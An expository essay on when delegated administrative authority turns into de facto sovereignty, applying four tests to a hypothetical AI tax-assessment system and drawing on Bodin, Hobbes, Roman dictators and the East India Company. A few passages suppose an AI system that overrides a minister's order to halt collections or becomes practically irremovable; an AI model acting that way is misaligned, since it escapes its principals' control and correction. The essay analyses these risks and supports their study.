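# When Delegated Administrative Authority Becomes De Facto Sovereignty

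## The question and four proposed tests

Governments do most of their work by delegation. A parliament or a minister holds a legal power, and officials, companies or computer systems exercise it from day to day. These agents have delegated administrative authority, which means they run part of a government on someone else's behalf. De facto sovereignty is the highest effective authority over a people or territory, with or without a legal title. An agent can move from delegated authority to de facto sovereignty while the law stays the same, and it is hard to say what the change consists of. The four candidate answers are that the agent has the final say, that withdrawing the delegation has become too damaging, that the agent commands the means of enforcement, and that officials have come to treat its decisions as binding.

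In a hypothetical tax office, an AI system assesses every return. It compares each return with data from employers and banks, calculates the tax due and prepares a notice. Once a week the finance minister signs the results, several hundred thousand at a time. Legally, the minister decides what each taxpayer owes, but no minister has ever changed a figure. Taxpayers can object, and a court hears the disputes that remain. What would have to change for the system to rule in tax matters instead of the minister?

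Real tax authorities already automate some assessments. The South African Revenue Service had automatically assessed more than 6.9 million returns by 30 September 2026, a fifth more than a year earlier, according to ITWeb's *SARS's expanded auto assessments pay off* (2026). Malinga (2026) reported in *SARS uses AI to handle 3m taxpayer interactions annually* that nearly 98% of the taxpayers accepted the result. The commissioner says the service keeps humans accountable.

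Automation does not always involve AI. In the German state of Baden-Württemberg, computers handled 18% of income-tax cases from start to finish in 2025 because a risk-management system without AI had found no reason for an official to look at them. The finance ministry explained this to opposition members who had assumed AI was responsible, in a reply that the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg published as *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Steuerverwaltung* (2026). North Rhine-Westphalia, by contrast, has been testing an AI tool since May 2025 that picks out returns that need no human check, according to the tax journal Gestaltende Steuerberatung in *Nordrhein-Westfalen weitet Pilotprojekt aus* (2026).

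The Australian Taxation Office denies using AI to make compliance decisions or to determine anyone's obligations. Santhebennur (2026), in *ATO denies using AI for taxpayer obligations*, reported the denial after a tax specialist had asked how the office could issue more than 84,000 director penalty notices in one financial year. Outsiders may find it hard to tell how much an office has delegated, and the office may not know the risks of its own AI use. The US Internal Revenue Service has hundreds of uses for AI and has yet to assess the risks of some of them, as Cohn (2026) reported in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*.

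### Delegation, authority and sovereignty

Delegation means giving someone power to act on one's behalf while keeping the right to direct its use or withdraw it. The person or body that delegates is the principal, and the person, organisation or AI system that acts for the principal is the agent. In the tax office, the minister is the principal and the AI system is the agent, although the minister's own powers come from parliament.

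The right to withdraw a delegated power does not always include the right to direct its use. Under Australian federal law, a minister who delegates a statutory power can normally revoke the delegation and can still use the power personally. But the minister cannot tell the delegate how to decide unless parliament has provided for it, as the Australian Government Solicitor explains in *Delegations, authorisations and the Carltona principle* (2022). An official can also act under an implied authorisation, and the act then counts in law as the minister's own. The High Court of Australia accepted such an authorisation in a case about the tax commissioner's power to demand information, partly because no commissioner could deal personally with millions of assessments. Large administrations have long issued decisions in the name of someone who never saw them, so the signature in the imagined tax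 office is not in itself a sign that anything has gone wrong.

Formal authority is the legal or contractual right to decide. Effective authority is actual control over the decision, whoever holds the right. Aghion and Tirole call it real authority in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) draws a similar distinction in the history of imperial China between the emperor's right to decide and his ministers' capacity to process the information that governing required. Niu argues that effective authority gradually shifts towards whoever filters the record and writes the draft, because approving a polished draft takes less effort than reconstructing the evidence behind it. The formal decision-maker still signs.

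Rubber-stamping is approving an agent's proposals without examining them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists what reviewers need for their approval to offer any protection: adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. A minister who has to sign several hundred thousand assessments in a week lacks at least the time to examine them.

Sovereignty in law means supreme authority within a territory, which is the core definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Sovereignty*. Authority here is a right to command, not just the ability to make people comply. A sovereign's authority is supreme, unlike that of a police chief or a company executive. De facto sovereignty still requires supremacy but does not require a right to command.

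If sovereignty required a right to rule, an agent with borrowed power could never be sovereign, and we could answer the question about the tax office without examining how the office works. Many traditional theorists held this view. In *Sovereignty*, Ford (1998) records the old inference that a sovereign's authority must be perpetual, "not merely delegated for a time", as well as unconditional and indivisible. He adds that critics have attacked these inferences, partly because actual states rarely fit them well. Bodin and Hobbes had already worried about the case of a ruler who lends out all power for a term.

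In *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1919) defined the state as the community that successfully claims a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within its territory. By "legitimate" he meant that people consider the force legitimate, so his definition concerns what people believe and obey, and it applies to rulers whether or not they have a good title to rule.

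### The four tests

**Final say** is the power to make a decision that nobody else can overrule. A failed attempt by a minister, auditor or judge to change an assessment would show it. A low rate of reversal is much weaker evidence. One would expect South Africa's 98% acceptance rate if the assessments were accurate, but also if most taxpayers had no means of checking them.

The same difficulty affects comparisons between countries. In data for 2016 to 2024, Niu found that countries with more capable and more digital administrations had fewer publicly visible AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. Niu suspects that such administrations handle failures out of public sight. But the pattern would be the same if they had fewer failures, so the finding is only suggestive.

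**Practical irreversibility** means that the principal can legally withdraw a delegation but could not bear the consequences. The ministry could test for this by switching the system off for one filing season and seeing whether it can still raise the revenue. Without such a trial, an investigator can count the staff who know how to assess a return by hand.

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), which applies principal-agent theory to public administration, describes how lost capability and sunk costs limit a government's ability to revoke or renegotiate the arrangement once AI has replaced human expertise. Sometimes the staff shortage comes before the automation. Berlin's finance department, the Senatsverwaltung für Finanzen, told the city's parliament in *Wie holen wir die mehr als 800 Millionen Euro echte Steuerschulden rein?* (2025) that the German law on fully automated tax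 assessment was meant to offset dwindling personnel. An office that automates because it is short of staff may have no easy way to return to human assessment, even on the day it starts.

The test has to name a particular agent, because a ministry that cannot return to manual work may still be able to replace one supplier's system with another's within a year. Such a ministry depends on automation but not on the particular system it uses. An agent can also be indispensable without being in charge, as the operators of a city's waterworks are.

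**Control of enforcement** is command of the people, money or machines that put decisions into effect. Weber held that organised rule requires a staff that obeys and the material means of administration, and he thought the staff's fear of losing pay and honour was the decisive bond between them and the ruler. A conflict of orders can show who controls enforcement. Suppose the minister suspends collection from flood victims, but the system keeps instructing banks to debit the victims' accounts. If the banks and the collection staff follow the system, it controls enforcement.

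A system can influence the staff's priorities without commanding the staff. The South African tax service uses models to predict which debts it is most likely to recover, and Malinga reports that officials use the predictions to decide where to act first. An investigator would still have to check which actions a system can technically initiate, since its access may go beyond its written mandate.

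**Recognition by officials** means that officials treat someone's decisions as the binding standard for their own work. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the term "rule of recognition" for the shared practice by which officials identify what counts as law. If a clerk thinks the system's figure is wrong under the tax statute but enters it as the correct tax anyway, and colleagues would criticise doing anything else as a mistake, the system's output has become the standard.

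Niu retells an ancient experiment of roughly this kind. Zhao Gao, chancellor under the second emperor of the Qin dynasty, wanted to revolt but doubted that the court would obey him. He presented the emperor with a deer and called it a horse. Some officials said nothing, some agreed that it was a horse, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later used the law to punish those who had said deer. He learned from the experiment who would go along with him, but not whether they accepted his word as binding or were simply afraid. That difference matters for recognition, so an investigator needs the officials' reasons as well as a record of what they did.

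### The tests applied to the tax office

In the tax office as first described, the system does not have the final say, because a court can change its assessments. Germany already has an arrangement much like this. An automated assessment there has full legal effect, and taxpayers can appeal it just as they would an official's, according to Legal 500's *Germany Tax Disputes* (2025). Taxpayers can use a field on the return to explain why an official should handle the case. If a notice carries a review proviso, the tax office can cancel or amend the notice while the proviso lasts, according to *Desk audit under German tax procedure law* (2026) by the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages.

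Most taxpayers never object to the system's figure, so it stands. The system still doesn't have the final say, provided that a court would have given an objection a real hearing. If the court merely sent each objection back to the same system and adopted its reply, the system would have the final say, even though taxpayers would keep a formal right of appeal.

Whether the delegation is irreversible in practice depends on facts the description left out. Suppose the ministry dismissed its human assessors ten years ago and would need five years to train replacements. The state cannot wait five years for its revenue, so the delegation is irreversible in practice, even though the court corrects the system's assessments every week.

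Parliament could also produce the opposite result by abolishing appeals and forbidding the minister to alter an assessment, while keeping a trained reserve of assessors and the power to end the arrangement at a month's notice. The system would then have the final say on every return, but the delegation would be entirely reversible.

The minister controls enforcement as long as the collection staff and the banks follow the minister's orders. Connecting the system directly to the banks would let it enforce its own assessments, but it would control enforcement only if the ministry could not stop the payments. The four tests are distinct, but that change would also affect the results of the others. A ministry that cannot stop the payments cannot fully withdraw the delegation, and a court that orders a refund needs another way to have it paid.

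Recognition is the least clear of the four tests in this office. The clerks treat the system's figure as the tax due. If asked why, they would probably point to the minister's signature or the statute, which means that they recognise the minister or parliament and follow the system for that reason. It would be different if they kept applying the system's figures after the minister had lawfully withdrawn its mandate.

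The tests diverge partly because final say concerns individual decisions, while practical irreversibility concerns the arrangement that produces them. Someone who thinks ruling means settling cases will not think a system rules if a court corrects it every week, however hard it would be to replace. If the system's decisions can't be appealed but it can be removed with a month's notice, someone who thinks ruling means being impossible to remove will regard its power as only delegated.

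### One function and all functions

Even if the system met all four tests, it would meet them only for tax. Final say over one function lets its holder settle one class of questions, but general supremacy also includes the power to decide who settles which questions and to take a function away from whoever has it.

Courts of last resort and independent central banks have the final say on some matters, but they are not generally regarded as sovereign. A court's ruling settles the case before it, but the legislature can often change the statute for future cases, and the court neither sets its own budget nor commands the police who carry out its judgments. A central bank may set an interest rate that no minister can reverse, but it does so under a mandate from a law or a treaty.

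Some theorists, however, allow for sovereignty over a limited range of matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of many European Union member states, which are sovereign in defence but not in currency or trade policy. Even this limited sovereignty requires supremacy within its range. Unappealable assessments would therefore not be enough to make the tax system sovereign. Parliament would also have to be unable to change the tax rates or give the work of assessment to somebody else.

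Taxation is also unusual because every other government function needs money. An agent that could withhold revenue from the courts and the army might use that ability to gain power over matters that nobody had delegated to it. This would depend on whether it controlled enforcement, because an agent that only calculates what people owe has no revenue to withhold.

### Who rules, and who rules well or rightfully

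None of the four tests depends on whether the decisions are good. Weber thought that sociology could define the state only by its characteristic means, not by its ends, and the same restriction is useful here. A system that taxed everyone accurately and fairly, and that nobody could overrule or remove, would rule in tax matters just as a cruel one would.

The quality of a system's results therefore does not show whether the minister remains in control. A system might send thousands of unlawful demands on the orders of a minister who could stop them with a telephone call.

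Having effective authority is different from having a right to rule. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, asks when people should delegate governance tasks to AI systems. He looks for guidance in administrative law, which has long dealt with agencies that know more than the legislatures that created them and may stray from their original goals. He warns that delegation can harm both the legitimacy of governance and its results. An agent could have effective authority yet govern badly and without legitimacy, and a minister who had lost control of the tax office might still be the only person with a right to run it.

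## Bodin and Hobbes on power lent for a term

The Roman Republic repeatedly appointed dictators, each with authority over the whole state for a limited purpose, and for about three centuries they gave that authority back. The French jurist Jean Bodin and the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes both used these dictators to work out when someone who governs on borrowed power is a sovereign and when he is only looking after that power for its owner.

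### The Roman dictatorship

Two consuls, elected each year by the citizens, normally headed the Roman Republic. In an emergency, one consul could name a dictator, who outranked every other magistrate, including the consuls. The office came with a particular task, which was often a war but could be as small as holding an election. In 363 BC a dictator whose task was to drive a ritual nail into a temple wall began raising an army instead, and he had to resign.

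Ancient authors also describe a time limit. Dictators served "for six months only", according to Appianus in *Civil Wars*, a Greek history of Rome's internal conflicts. The modern historian Mark Wilson doubts that such a rule bound most of them. Some stayed longer, and dictators were usually obliged to resign once their task was complete, according to the summary of Wilson's findings in the review *Dictator* (2022). Only one of the 66 dictators on record tried to outstay his mandate. Díaz Fernández (2023), in *Mark B. Wilson, Dictator. The Evolution of the Roman Dictatorship*, attributes this restraint to custom rather than statute and adds that most of the ancient accounts are late and coloured by how Sulla and Caesar eventually used the office.

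A dictator could put people to death without trial, but the tribunes, whose job was to protect the common people, kept their powers while he was in office. When the dictator Papirius condemned his second-in-command for disobeying an order not to fight, the man's father appealed to the tribunes and the people. In Livy's *Ab urbe condita*, the father calls the people a judge with more power than the dictatorship.

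The dictatorship lapsed after 202 BC. Lucius Cornelius Sulla revived it 120 years later, after winning a civil war. Both consuls were dead, so he had the Senate choose a temporary magistrate to hold elections. He then wrote to this magistrate proposing a dictator who would serve, with no fixed term, until Rome, Italy and the government were stable, and recommended himself for the post. Appianus writes that the Romans accepted this "pretence of an election" because they had no chance of a lawful one and felt that the matter was largely out of their control. Sulla resigned voluntarily in 79 BC.

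Julius Caesar removed the dictatorship's time limit in stages. He was dictator for eleven days in 49 BC and again in 48 and 47 BC, then received a ten-year term in 46 BC. Early in 44 BC he became dictator *perpetuo*, and his opponents killed him less than two months later. The word is usually translated as "in perpetuity", but Wilson takes it to mean "without interruption", so that Caesar would have kept the office for as long as he saw fit.

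### Bodin on borrowed power

Bodin published *Six Books of the Commonwealth* in 1576, during the French Wars of Religion. In it he argues that sovereignty is absolute and perpetual power. It is absolute if only the laws of God and nature limit it. Because it must also be perpetual, the dictators were not sovereign. A people or a prince can give someone absolute power for a period, but when the period ends the holder becomes an ordinary subject again. Even while he governs, he is only a custodian. Bodin compares the giver to someone who lends or pawns his goods and still owns them.

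Bodin tested the rule on harder cases. *The six books of a common-weale*, the unabridged English translation of 1606, gives them most fully. Each year the Greek city of Cnidus chose officials whom nobody could call to account, during their year or afterwards. The Senate of Milan could annul the decrees of its absent ruler, the king of Spain, and nobody could appeal against what it did. Both had the final say over most of what they decided, but Bodin denied that either was sovereign, because the officials had to hand back their power at the end of the year and the king could revoke the Senate's power whenever he liked. In his view, having the final say does not make an agent sovereign while somebody else can take back the power to decide.

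Although Bodin defines sovereignty as perpetual, he admits that a king who rules only for his own lifetime can be sovereign, because otherwise no elected king would be. Someone who receives absolute power for life from a people is sovereign if the power is an outright gift, but not if he holds it as the people's officer or lieutenant. The French king Charles IX granted his brother, the Duke of Anjou, an enormous lieutenancy with no end date, but under the letters of appointment it lasted only during the king's pleasure, so Bodin concluded that the duke was not sovereign.

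Bodin also argues that it would be absurd for a lieutenant's power to be sovereign, because he could then turn it against his own prince, and the subject would command his lord. This shows only that the lieutenant has no right to do so, and Bodin knew that such things happened. If a magistrate stays on after his term because the giver of his power lets him, he governs on sufferance and is still not sovereign. If he stays by force he is a tyrant, but "The tyrant is a true sovereign for all that." Bodin compares him to a robber, whose possession of the stolen goods is real even though it is illegal.

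This concession makes sovereignty depend on who actually possesses the power. The custodian lacks sovereignty because the owner still possesses the power through him, and the usurper has it because he has driven the owner out. But until the last day of the term, a dictator who will resign may govern exactly like one who won't. An observer could check earlier whether the ruler can still step into the work he has delegated, by taking over a case or forestalling a decision, as Bodin says a true sovereign always can. An Australian minister can similarly still use a statutory power after delegating it. A ruler who could no longer step in would have only "the bare name of a prince", which is roughly what the Mughal emperor kept when the East India Company governed Bengal.

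### Hobbes's four elected kings

In *De Cive*, first printed in 1642, Hobbes argued that a people can hold rights and make decisions only as an assembly that votes by majority. He thought this assembly exists only while there is a publicly known day and place for it to meet. If the citizens hand over power and go home without setting a day and place to meet again, they stop being a people and become a crowd of individuals who cannot jointly own anything or take anything back.

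Such an assembly may elect a king for a limited time, such as his lifetime. Hobbes distinguishes four cases by what the citizens arrange before they leave, and compares each with a monarch who hands over his government when he goes to sleep.

If the citizens leave without arranging another meeting, the people ceases to exist, and the king has absolute power even though they chose him only for life. Natural law obliges him to prevent chaos at his death, but he decides whether to name an heir or set a date for a new election. Similarly, a monarch with no heir who entrusts the government to someone until he wakes, then dies in his sleep, has in effect given his kingdom away.

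The people may instead fix a time and place to meet after the king's death. They then still own the supreme power, and the king only has the use of it, like someone who may live in a house for life but cannot bequeath it. When the king dies, the power returns to the people without a new agreement. The people are like a monarch who leaves a minister in charge while he sleeps and takes the government back on waking.

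If the citizens have also arranged to meet during the king's term, Hobbes considers him the "Prime Officer of the People", not a monarch. The citizens may dismiss him early, just as a monarch who is awake can recall his minister at any time. Hobbes puts the Roman dictators in this category.

Finally, the citizens may agree to meet only when the king summons them. This dissolves the people at once and makes the king absolute. Even if he promised to call them together, the promise does not bind him, because the people he made it to no longer exists. Hobbes compares this people to a monarch who cannot wake unless his minister consents, and says that such a monarch loses his power and his life together.

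Hobbes takes his Roman evidence from a quarrel during the war against Hannibal. The dictator Quintus Fabius Maximus meant to punish his deputy Minucius for attacking against orders, and the people responded by giving Minucius equal power. In Plutarch's *Life of Fabius Maximus*, the episode looks less like a dismissal. Although Fabius was unpopular, the people did not dare to force him to resign and only divided the command. They acted at the urging of a tribune, Metilius, who alone dared to speak because he had personal immunity and his was the only office that kept its powers under a dictator. The people's ability to act against Fabius therefore depended on both their right to meet and a tribune he could not silence.

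### Tuck's sleeping sovereign

The historian Richard Tuck took the title of *The Sleeping Sovereign* (2016) from Hobbes's comparison. In the book, he traces the distinction between sovereignty and government through Bodin, Hobbes and Rousseau, and connects it with the rise of democracy and the constitutional referendum. On Tuck's reading, the citizens of a large modern state, who cannot govern it from day to day, can still be sovereign if they authorise the government and occasionally decide fundamental questions themselves.

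The elected king whose people will meet again after his death fits this reading well. But Hobbes also describes two arrangements under which the people never wakes, so a modern electorate's position depends on what can wake it. In *Wrestling with Popular Sovereignty*, a review of Tuck's book, the American legal scholar Levinson (2017) finds that this differs between the federal government and many states in the United States. James Madison praised the federal constitution for excluding the people as a body from government, a condition Levinson compares to a coma. Many states, by contrast, let voters decide questions by referendum or recall an official before the end of a term.

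Levinson also discusses the British referendum on leaving the European Union. The vote was formally advisory, but members of parliament treated it as an order, and he concludes that Britain had in practice given up the doctrine that parliament is sovereign. Hobbes's cases give a reason to doubt this, because parliament called the referendum and British voters cannot call one themselves. In that respect they resemble the people who have agreed to meet only when the king summons them.

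### Can the principal act without the agent?

Hobbes's argument suggests a test for any delegation: whether the principal can act again without the agent's help. Suppose a parliament gives a chief minister full power to govern for five years, and the law allows only the minister to summon parliament. The members go home but keep their seats and salaries. By statute, the minister's powers lapse at the end of the term, but if the minister sends no summons, parliament cannot lawfully meet.

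The members now have no lawful way to declare the term over, appoint a successor, or repeal the rule about summonses. If two hundred of them met in a hotel and voted, officials could reasonably treat the result as the opinion of two hundred private persons. Bodin and Hobbes would both conclude that the minister is sovereign, but they would date the change differently. For Bodin, the minister was a custodian for five years and then became a tyrant, and so a sovereign, by using force to stay in office. For Hobbes, the minister became sovereign on the day the members went home, and the five-year limit never had any effect.

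A small change in the rules on when parliament meets reverses Hobbes's verdict, even though the minister's powers over the country stay the same. If parliament by law meets every January whether or not anyone summons it, the minister is an officer whom the members can dismiss. If parliament meets automatically only on the day the term ends, nobody can stop the minister for five years, but the power then returns to parliament without the minister's cooperation.

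Members need a lawful date to sit, but they also have to know about it, reach the building, and find officials who will carry out their decisions. A fixed January sitting may not be enough if the minister controls the only channel through which members receive notices. The test therefore has to cover every step between the principal's wish to act and an effective decision. The same holds for narrower powers over an agent, such as the power to remove the head of an agency, which is of no use to a principal who cannot exercise it without help.

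A principal who is a single person is in a better position because, as Hobbes observes, a monarch, unlike an assembly, can always exercise his authority. A finance minister who has delegated tax assessment to a computer system does not need to be convened. But a single person can be a child, or ill, or a prisoner. An under-age king's nearest relative stood to gain most if the king never took back the government. According to Bodin, an old Scottish law entrusted the kingdom to that relative, and the Scots abolished it because of the danger to the child.

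### A right that exists only on paper

Hobbes writes about the people's right to meet, but they may keep that right after losing the ability to use it. The constitution may say that parliament sits in January while the minister's guards keep the doors locked. Sulla's Rome is a subtler example, because the assemblies went on meeting during his dictatorship. They elected consuls and offered him another consulship, which he declined. Formally, he seems to have been an officer like Fabius, whom the people could have met to dismiss. But Appianus reports that Sulla had freed more than 10,000 slaves who stood ready to obey him in the city, and had settled the soldiers of 23 legions on land across Italy. When a candidate for consul defied him, Sulla had the man killed in the Forum and told the assembled people that he had done it.

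Bodin can reply that possession decides the matter. If the minister's guards can keep parliament out, parliament has lost its power to a tyrant, regardless of the constitution. His remarks on Sulla show that this test is hard to apply. Bodin agreed with Cicero that Sulla's dictatorship was a cruel tyranny, but he also believed that Sulla had left the tribunes free to oppose him. In Appianus's account, Sulla cut the tribunes' power until it seemed destroyed and barred former tribunes from holding any other office. If that is right, the office that had led the people against Fabius still existed under Sulla, but men of standing avoided it.

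Hobbes also has a reply. He defines command as a right to command whenever nature makes it possible, and he thinks no one can sensibly be said to hold command on terms that prevent him from exercising it. He also accepts that a ruler loses authority once an enemy has taken the kingdom and further resistance is impossible. But he disagrees with Bodin about the usurper. Hobbes considers a citizen who seizes supreme power by force an enemy, who becomes a lawful monarch only if the citizens consent. Since Hobbes holds conquered people to the promises they make to avoid death, consent given out of fear would probably be enough. The disagreement then concerns the usurper's status between the seizure and the submission, when Bodin already considers him sovereign.

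Both replies save the argument by making it depend on facts that no constitution records, such as what the guards would do if the members arrived. Sulla's resignation does not settle those facts in his favour. Wilson thinks Sulla was following the old pattern by resigning once he judged his task complete, and earlier dictators had also stepped down by choice. But the test depends on what would have happened if they had refused. An earlier dictator would have faced working tribunes and, in Wilson's view, could not have counted on an army loyal to himself, although his reviewer in *Dictator* considers that debatable. Sulla had the army, and the Romans got their power back because he decided to return it.

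### A term renewed until it means nothing

Caesar's career suggests that a time limit may protect very little, since his dictatorship grew from eleven days to ten years and then to one with no end. Similarly, the parliament could meet every January for thirty years and extend the minister's term by another year each time.

Bodin would say that the minister governs only as long as parliament allows it, and is no more sovereign in the thirtieth year than in the first. He said the same of the Duke of Anjou, whose lieutenancy had no end date. Hobbes could answer that each extension is a decision by a principal who is awake, so thirty extensions show that parliament was in charge each time. These answers are good if the members could have refused. If the minister would have had them arrested for refusing, they had a legal right to refuse that they could not use, and the earlier replies apply.

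The answers are weaker if nobody threatens the members. After thirty years, perhaps no one outside the minister's staff knows how to run the treasury or the army, and the members renew the term each January because they fear what would happen otherwise. They can meet, vote and dismiss the minister without help, so the minister is still their officer by Hobbes's test, but may have been irremovable for years by the test of practical irreversibility. Bodin, in comparing the power to a loan, assumes that the owner can use the goods when they come back. This parliament would recover powers it no longer knew how to use and would have to lend them out again, quite possibly to the same minister.

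## The East India Company in Bengal

In August 1765 the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II granted the East India Company, an English trading company, the diwani, or right to collect revenue, of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. The diwani belonged to an office in his own administration, but within ten years the Company was governing the three provinces without reference to him and had stopped sending him money. The British parliament had never given the Company the diwani, but it began to control the Company's rule in 1773 and took over the government of India in 1858.

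### From Plassey to the diwani

The Company, which Elizabeth I had chartered in 1600, traded in Bengal under Mughal licences. The nawab, or governor, of Bengal was legally subordinate to the Mughal emperor but in practice ruled largely independently. In 1756 the nawab Siraj ud-Daulah captured Calcutta, the Company's main settlement there. Robert Clive, who commanded the Company's troops, retook the town, joined a plot against the nawab by his chief officers, and defeated him at Plassey in June 1757.

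The Company then installed Mir Jafar as nawab, replaced him in 1760 with his son-in-law Mir Kasim, and restored him in 1763 after quarrelling with Mir Kasim over duty-free trade. According to Aitchison's *A Collection of Treaties, Engagements, and Sunnuds*, compiled for British officials in India, the Company gained from these changes. Mir Kasim handed over three districts, and Mir Jafar later agreed to pay 500,000 rupees a month towards a war.

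Mir Kasim fled to the neighbouring state of Awadh and returned with its ruler and the emperor, Shah Alam. The Company's army defeated them at Buxar in October 1764. Shah Alam, who had been more a prisoner of Awadh's ruler than his ally, went over to the English camp. *Micro-history Lost in a Global Narrative* recounts that he sent the victorious commander a robe of honour he had worn himself. A month after the battle, he asked the English to put him in possession of Awadh and leave a few troops with him, "to show that I am protected by the English", in the translation that Aitchison prints.

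Mir Jafar died in January 1765, and the Company made his son sign a treaty before succeeding him as nawab. The treaty gave the Company the military defence of Bengal and let the new nawab keep only the troops he needed for his dignity, administration and revenue collection. He had to govern through a deputy, and he needed the Company's consent to dismiss that deputy or to appoint or dismiss revenue officials. The Company therefore controlled the main armed force in Bengal six months before it received the diwani.

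The emperor's grant, dated 12 August 1765, required the Company to guarantee him 26 lakhs a year, roughly £300,000, and meet the costs of the nawab's government. The Company could keep the remaining revenue because it had to maintain a large army to protect the provinces. The emperor ordered his descendants and ministers to leave the office with the Company "from generation to generation, for ever and ever". Four days later, a peace treaty with Awadh assigned him the districts of Kora and Allahabad for his upkeep. The treaty, which eCampusOntario's *Treaty Text* reproduces, also allowed Company troops to stay in Allahabad to protect him if he wanted them. The Company would now provide his guards and much of his income.

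When Shah Alam promised never to remove the Company, he gave up a principal's usual right to dismiss an agent. Bodin would have asked whether the emperor had given the diwani away outright or appointed the Company to an office. The grant supports both readings, because Shah Alam called the diwani a free gift, but a diwan was an imperial official and the Company owed a yearly payment.

The emperor also had very little power to give, since he had not controlled Bengal's taxes or troops before 1765. The Company took its effective authority from the nawabs by war and treaty, and the emperor gave it legal title to part of it. Clive wrote in 1765 that the Company must "become the Nabobs ourselves in Fact, if not in Name". According to *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (Srivastava 2022), he still wanted to keep a nawab in place as cover, because other European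 traders might refuse to pay a government that was openly the Company's.

### How tax collection became rule

Mughal government in Bengal had two branches. The diwani covered revenue and civil justice, and the nizamat covered the army, the police and criminal justice, according to the legal history *Government of India*. Formally, the Company ran the diwani and the nawab ran the nizamat, but the Company already commanded the army, and Muhammad Reza Khan managed both branches, as the Company's deputy in the diwani and the nawab's in the nizamat.

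The nawab had also agreed to live on an allowance. It began at about 53.9 lakhs a year. Two-thirds of it was for guards and attendants, whom he could employ "for the support of my dignity only". When he died in 1766, his sixteen-year-old brother accepted 41.9 lakhs and left the defence of the provinces entirely to the Company's discretion. Another brother accepted 31.8 lakhs in 1770, and two years later the Company cut the allowance to 16 lakhs. By then, Aitchison writes, the nawab's office was nominal.

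These sums explain much of how the Company went from tax collector to ruler. It paid its soldiers out of the revenue, and the soldiers kept anyone else from collecting it. A nawab who wanted his own army would have had to pay for it out of an allowance the Company set. The Company therefore controlled enforcement in Bengal, and neither the emperor nor the nawab had another army to send against it.

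Clive told the House of Commons in 1769 that the Company received between five and six million pounds a year and had 50,000 troops. *Government of India* puts the army at about 30,000 in roughly the same period, and says the Company was paying about a million pounds a year to the emperor, the nawab and other Indian dignitaries. The lower troop figure may be safer, since Clive's speech was about how great the Company had become, but even 30,000 men were far more than the nawab could pay.

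For the first few years the Company left revenue collection to Indian officials. But it was losing money while its employees made private fortunes, and in 1770 a famine killed more than a third of the people of Bengal. In 1771 the directors in London resolved to "stand forth as diwan" and have their own employees manage the revenue. Warren Hastings, who became governor of Bengal in 1772, carried this out. He moved the treasury from Murshidabad, the nawab's capital, to Calcutta, and turned the Company's revenue supervisors into district collectors.

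The Company also set up two courts in each district. The collector presided over the civil court as the emperor's diwan. In the criminal court, Muslim law officers explained Islamic law. The emperor had not granted the Company the nizamat, which included criminal justice, but the Company reorganised criminal justice under the same plan as the revenue.

Meanwhile the emperor was impatient to return to Delhi. The British advised against it, so he turned to the Marathas, a confederacy that was then overrunning northern India. They brought him into the city in December 1771, and he became their puppet. The Company stopped paying the 26 lakhs. In 1773 the Marathas made him grant them Kora and Allahabad, but his deputy there asked for British protection, arguing that the emperor had signed as a prisoner. The British sold both districts to the ruler of Awadh for 50 lakhs.

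The Company's refusal to honour a grant made under duress can be defended, but selling the land is harder to defend, since the Company could have held it for the emperor. The Company also kept the diwani after it stopped paying the tribute on which the diwani depended, and the emperor could do nothing about it. The end of the tribute is therefore better evidence than the grant of the diwani that he had lost Bengal. Until then, one could have argued that the Company governed on his terms.

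### A title without power

The Marathas held Shah Alam until 1803, when a British army under General Lake took him under its protection. The British gave him a pension of 60,000 rupees a month, later raised to 100,000. According to Aitchison, they did not let him or his successors grant titles, issue coins or travel beyond the neighbourhood of Delhi. The emperors still judged civil and criminal cases inside the palace.

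The Company went on using the emperor's name. Its rupees carried the name of Shah Alam until 1835, almost thirty years after his death. Its land regulations recognized imperial grants of tax-free land made before 12 August 1765 if the holder had taken possession. A familiar inscription also made coins easier to pass. People in Bengal had been accepting the Company's Calcutta rupees only at a discount, and in the treaty of February 1765 the nawab had to promise to punish anyone who did so.

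No Company official took instructions from Delhi, so none of this amounts to recognition by officials. But the emperor's title still mattered to other people. When the Company's Indian soldiers mutinied in 1857, those in Delhi asked Shah Alam's grandson, Bahadur Shah, to lead them. He wavered, then joined them. After the British retook the city, they convicted him on several charges, including "assuming the sovereignty of India", though his family had never signed that sovereignty away. They exiled him to Rangoon, where he died in 1862.

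### The Company's other principal

*The Government of India Act* explains that British authority in India had two legal sources, the Crown and Parliament and the emperor and other Indian rulers. The Company used each source against the other. In the seventeenth century its directors told their employees to obtain Mughal grants in the Company's name alone, not the English nation's, so that the English government could not claim jurisdiction through them. A century later Hastings argued that the Company's rights over the city of Benares rested on Mughal law and custom, not on any act of Parliament.

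In 1767, members of Parliament began to ask who owned the new revenues. Lord Chatham thought the Crown did. Others pointed out that the Mughals had granted the diwani to the Company, and the two sides put off the question when the Company agreed to pay the British state £400,000 a year. Many people assumed that the Company was rich, but in the summer of 1772 its directors admitted that it was £1,293,000 short of what it had to pay over the next three months.

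When Parliament lent the Company £1.4 million in 1773, it also changed how the Company governed. In the Regulating Act of that year, Parliament named the first governor-general, Hastings, and his four councillors. The Act also allowed the Crown to set up a supreme court in Calcutta with its own judges, and required the directors to give ministers copies of the letters they received about revenue and government. The directors took the loan, although they had said they would rather do without it than accept such terms.

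The Company stopped its annual payments to the emperor and the British state within a short time of each other. It stopped paying the emperor on its own authority, but Parliament agreed to suspend the £400,000 due to the state until the Company had repaid the loan. In exchange, the Company had to limit its dividend to 6% and show its accounts to the Treasury every six months.

Parliament was slower to say whose territory Bengal was. The Commons passed a motion that all land acquired by British subjects belonged to the Crown, but the prime minister, Lord North, did not press the point. The Regulating Act simply provided for the government of Bengal for as long as the Company possessed it. An act of 1784 put the Company's directors under a government board and forbade schemes of conquest. Parliament did not refer to the Crown's undoubted sovereignty over the Company's territories until 1813,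 as the constitutional historian Keith notes. The Company lost its remaining trade in 1833 and its power to govern in 1858.

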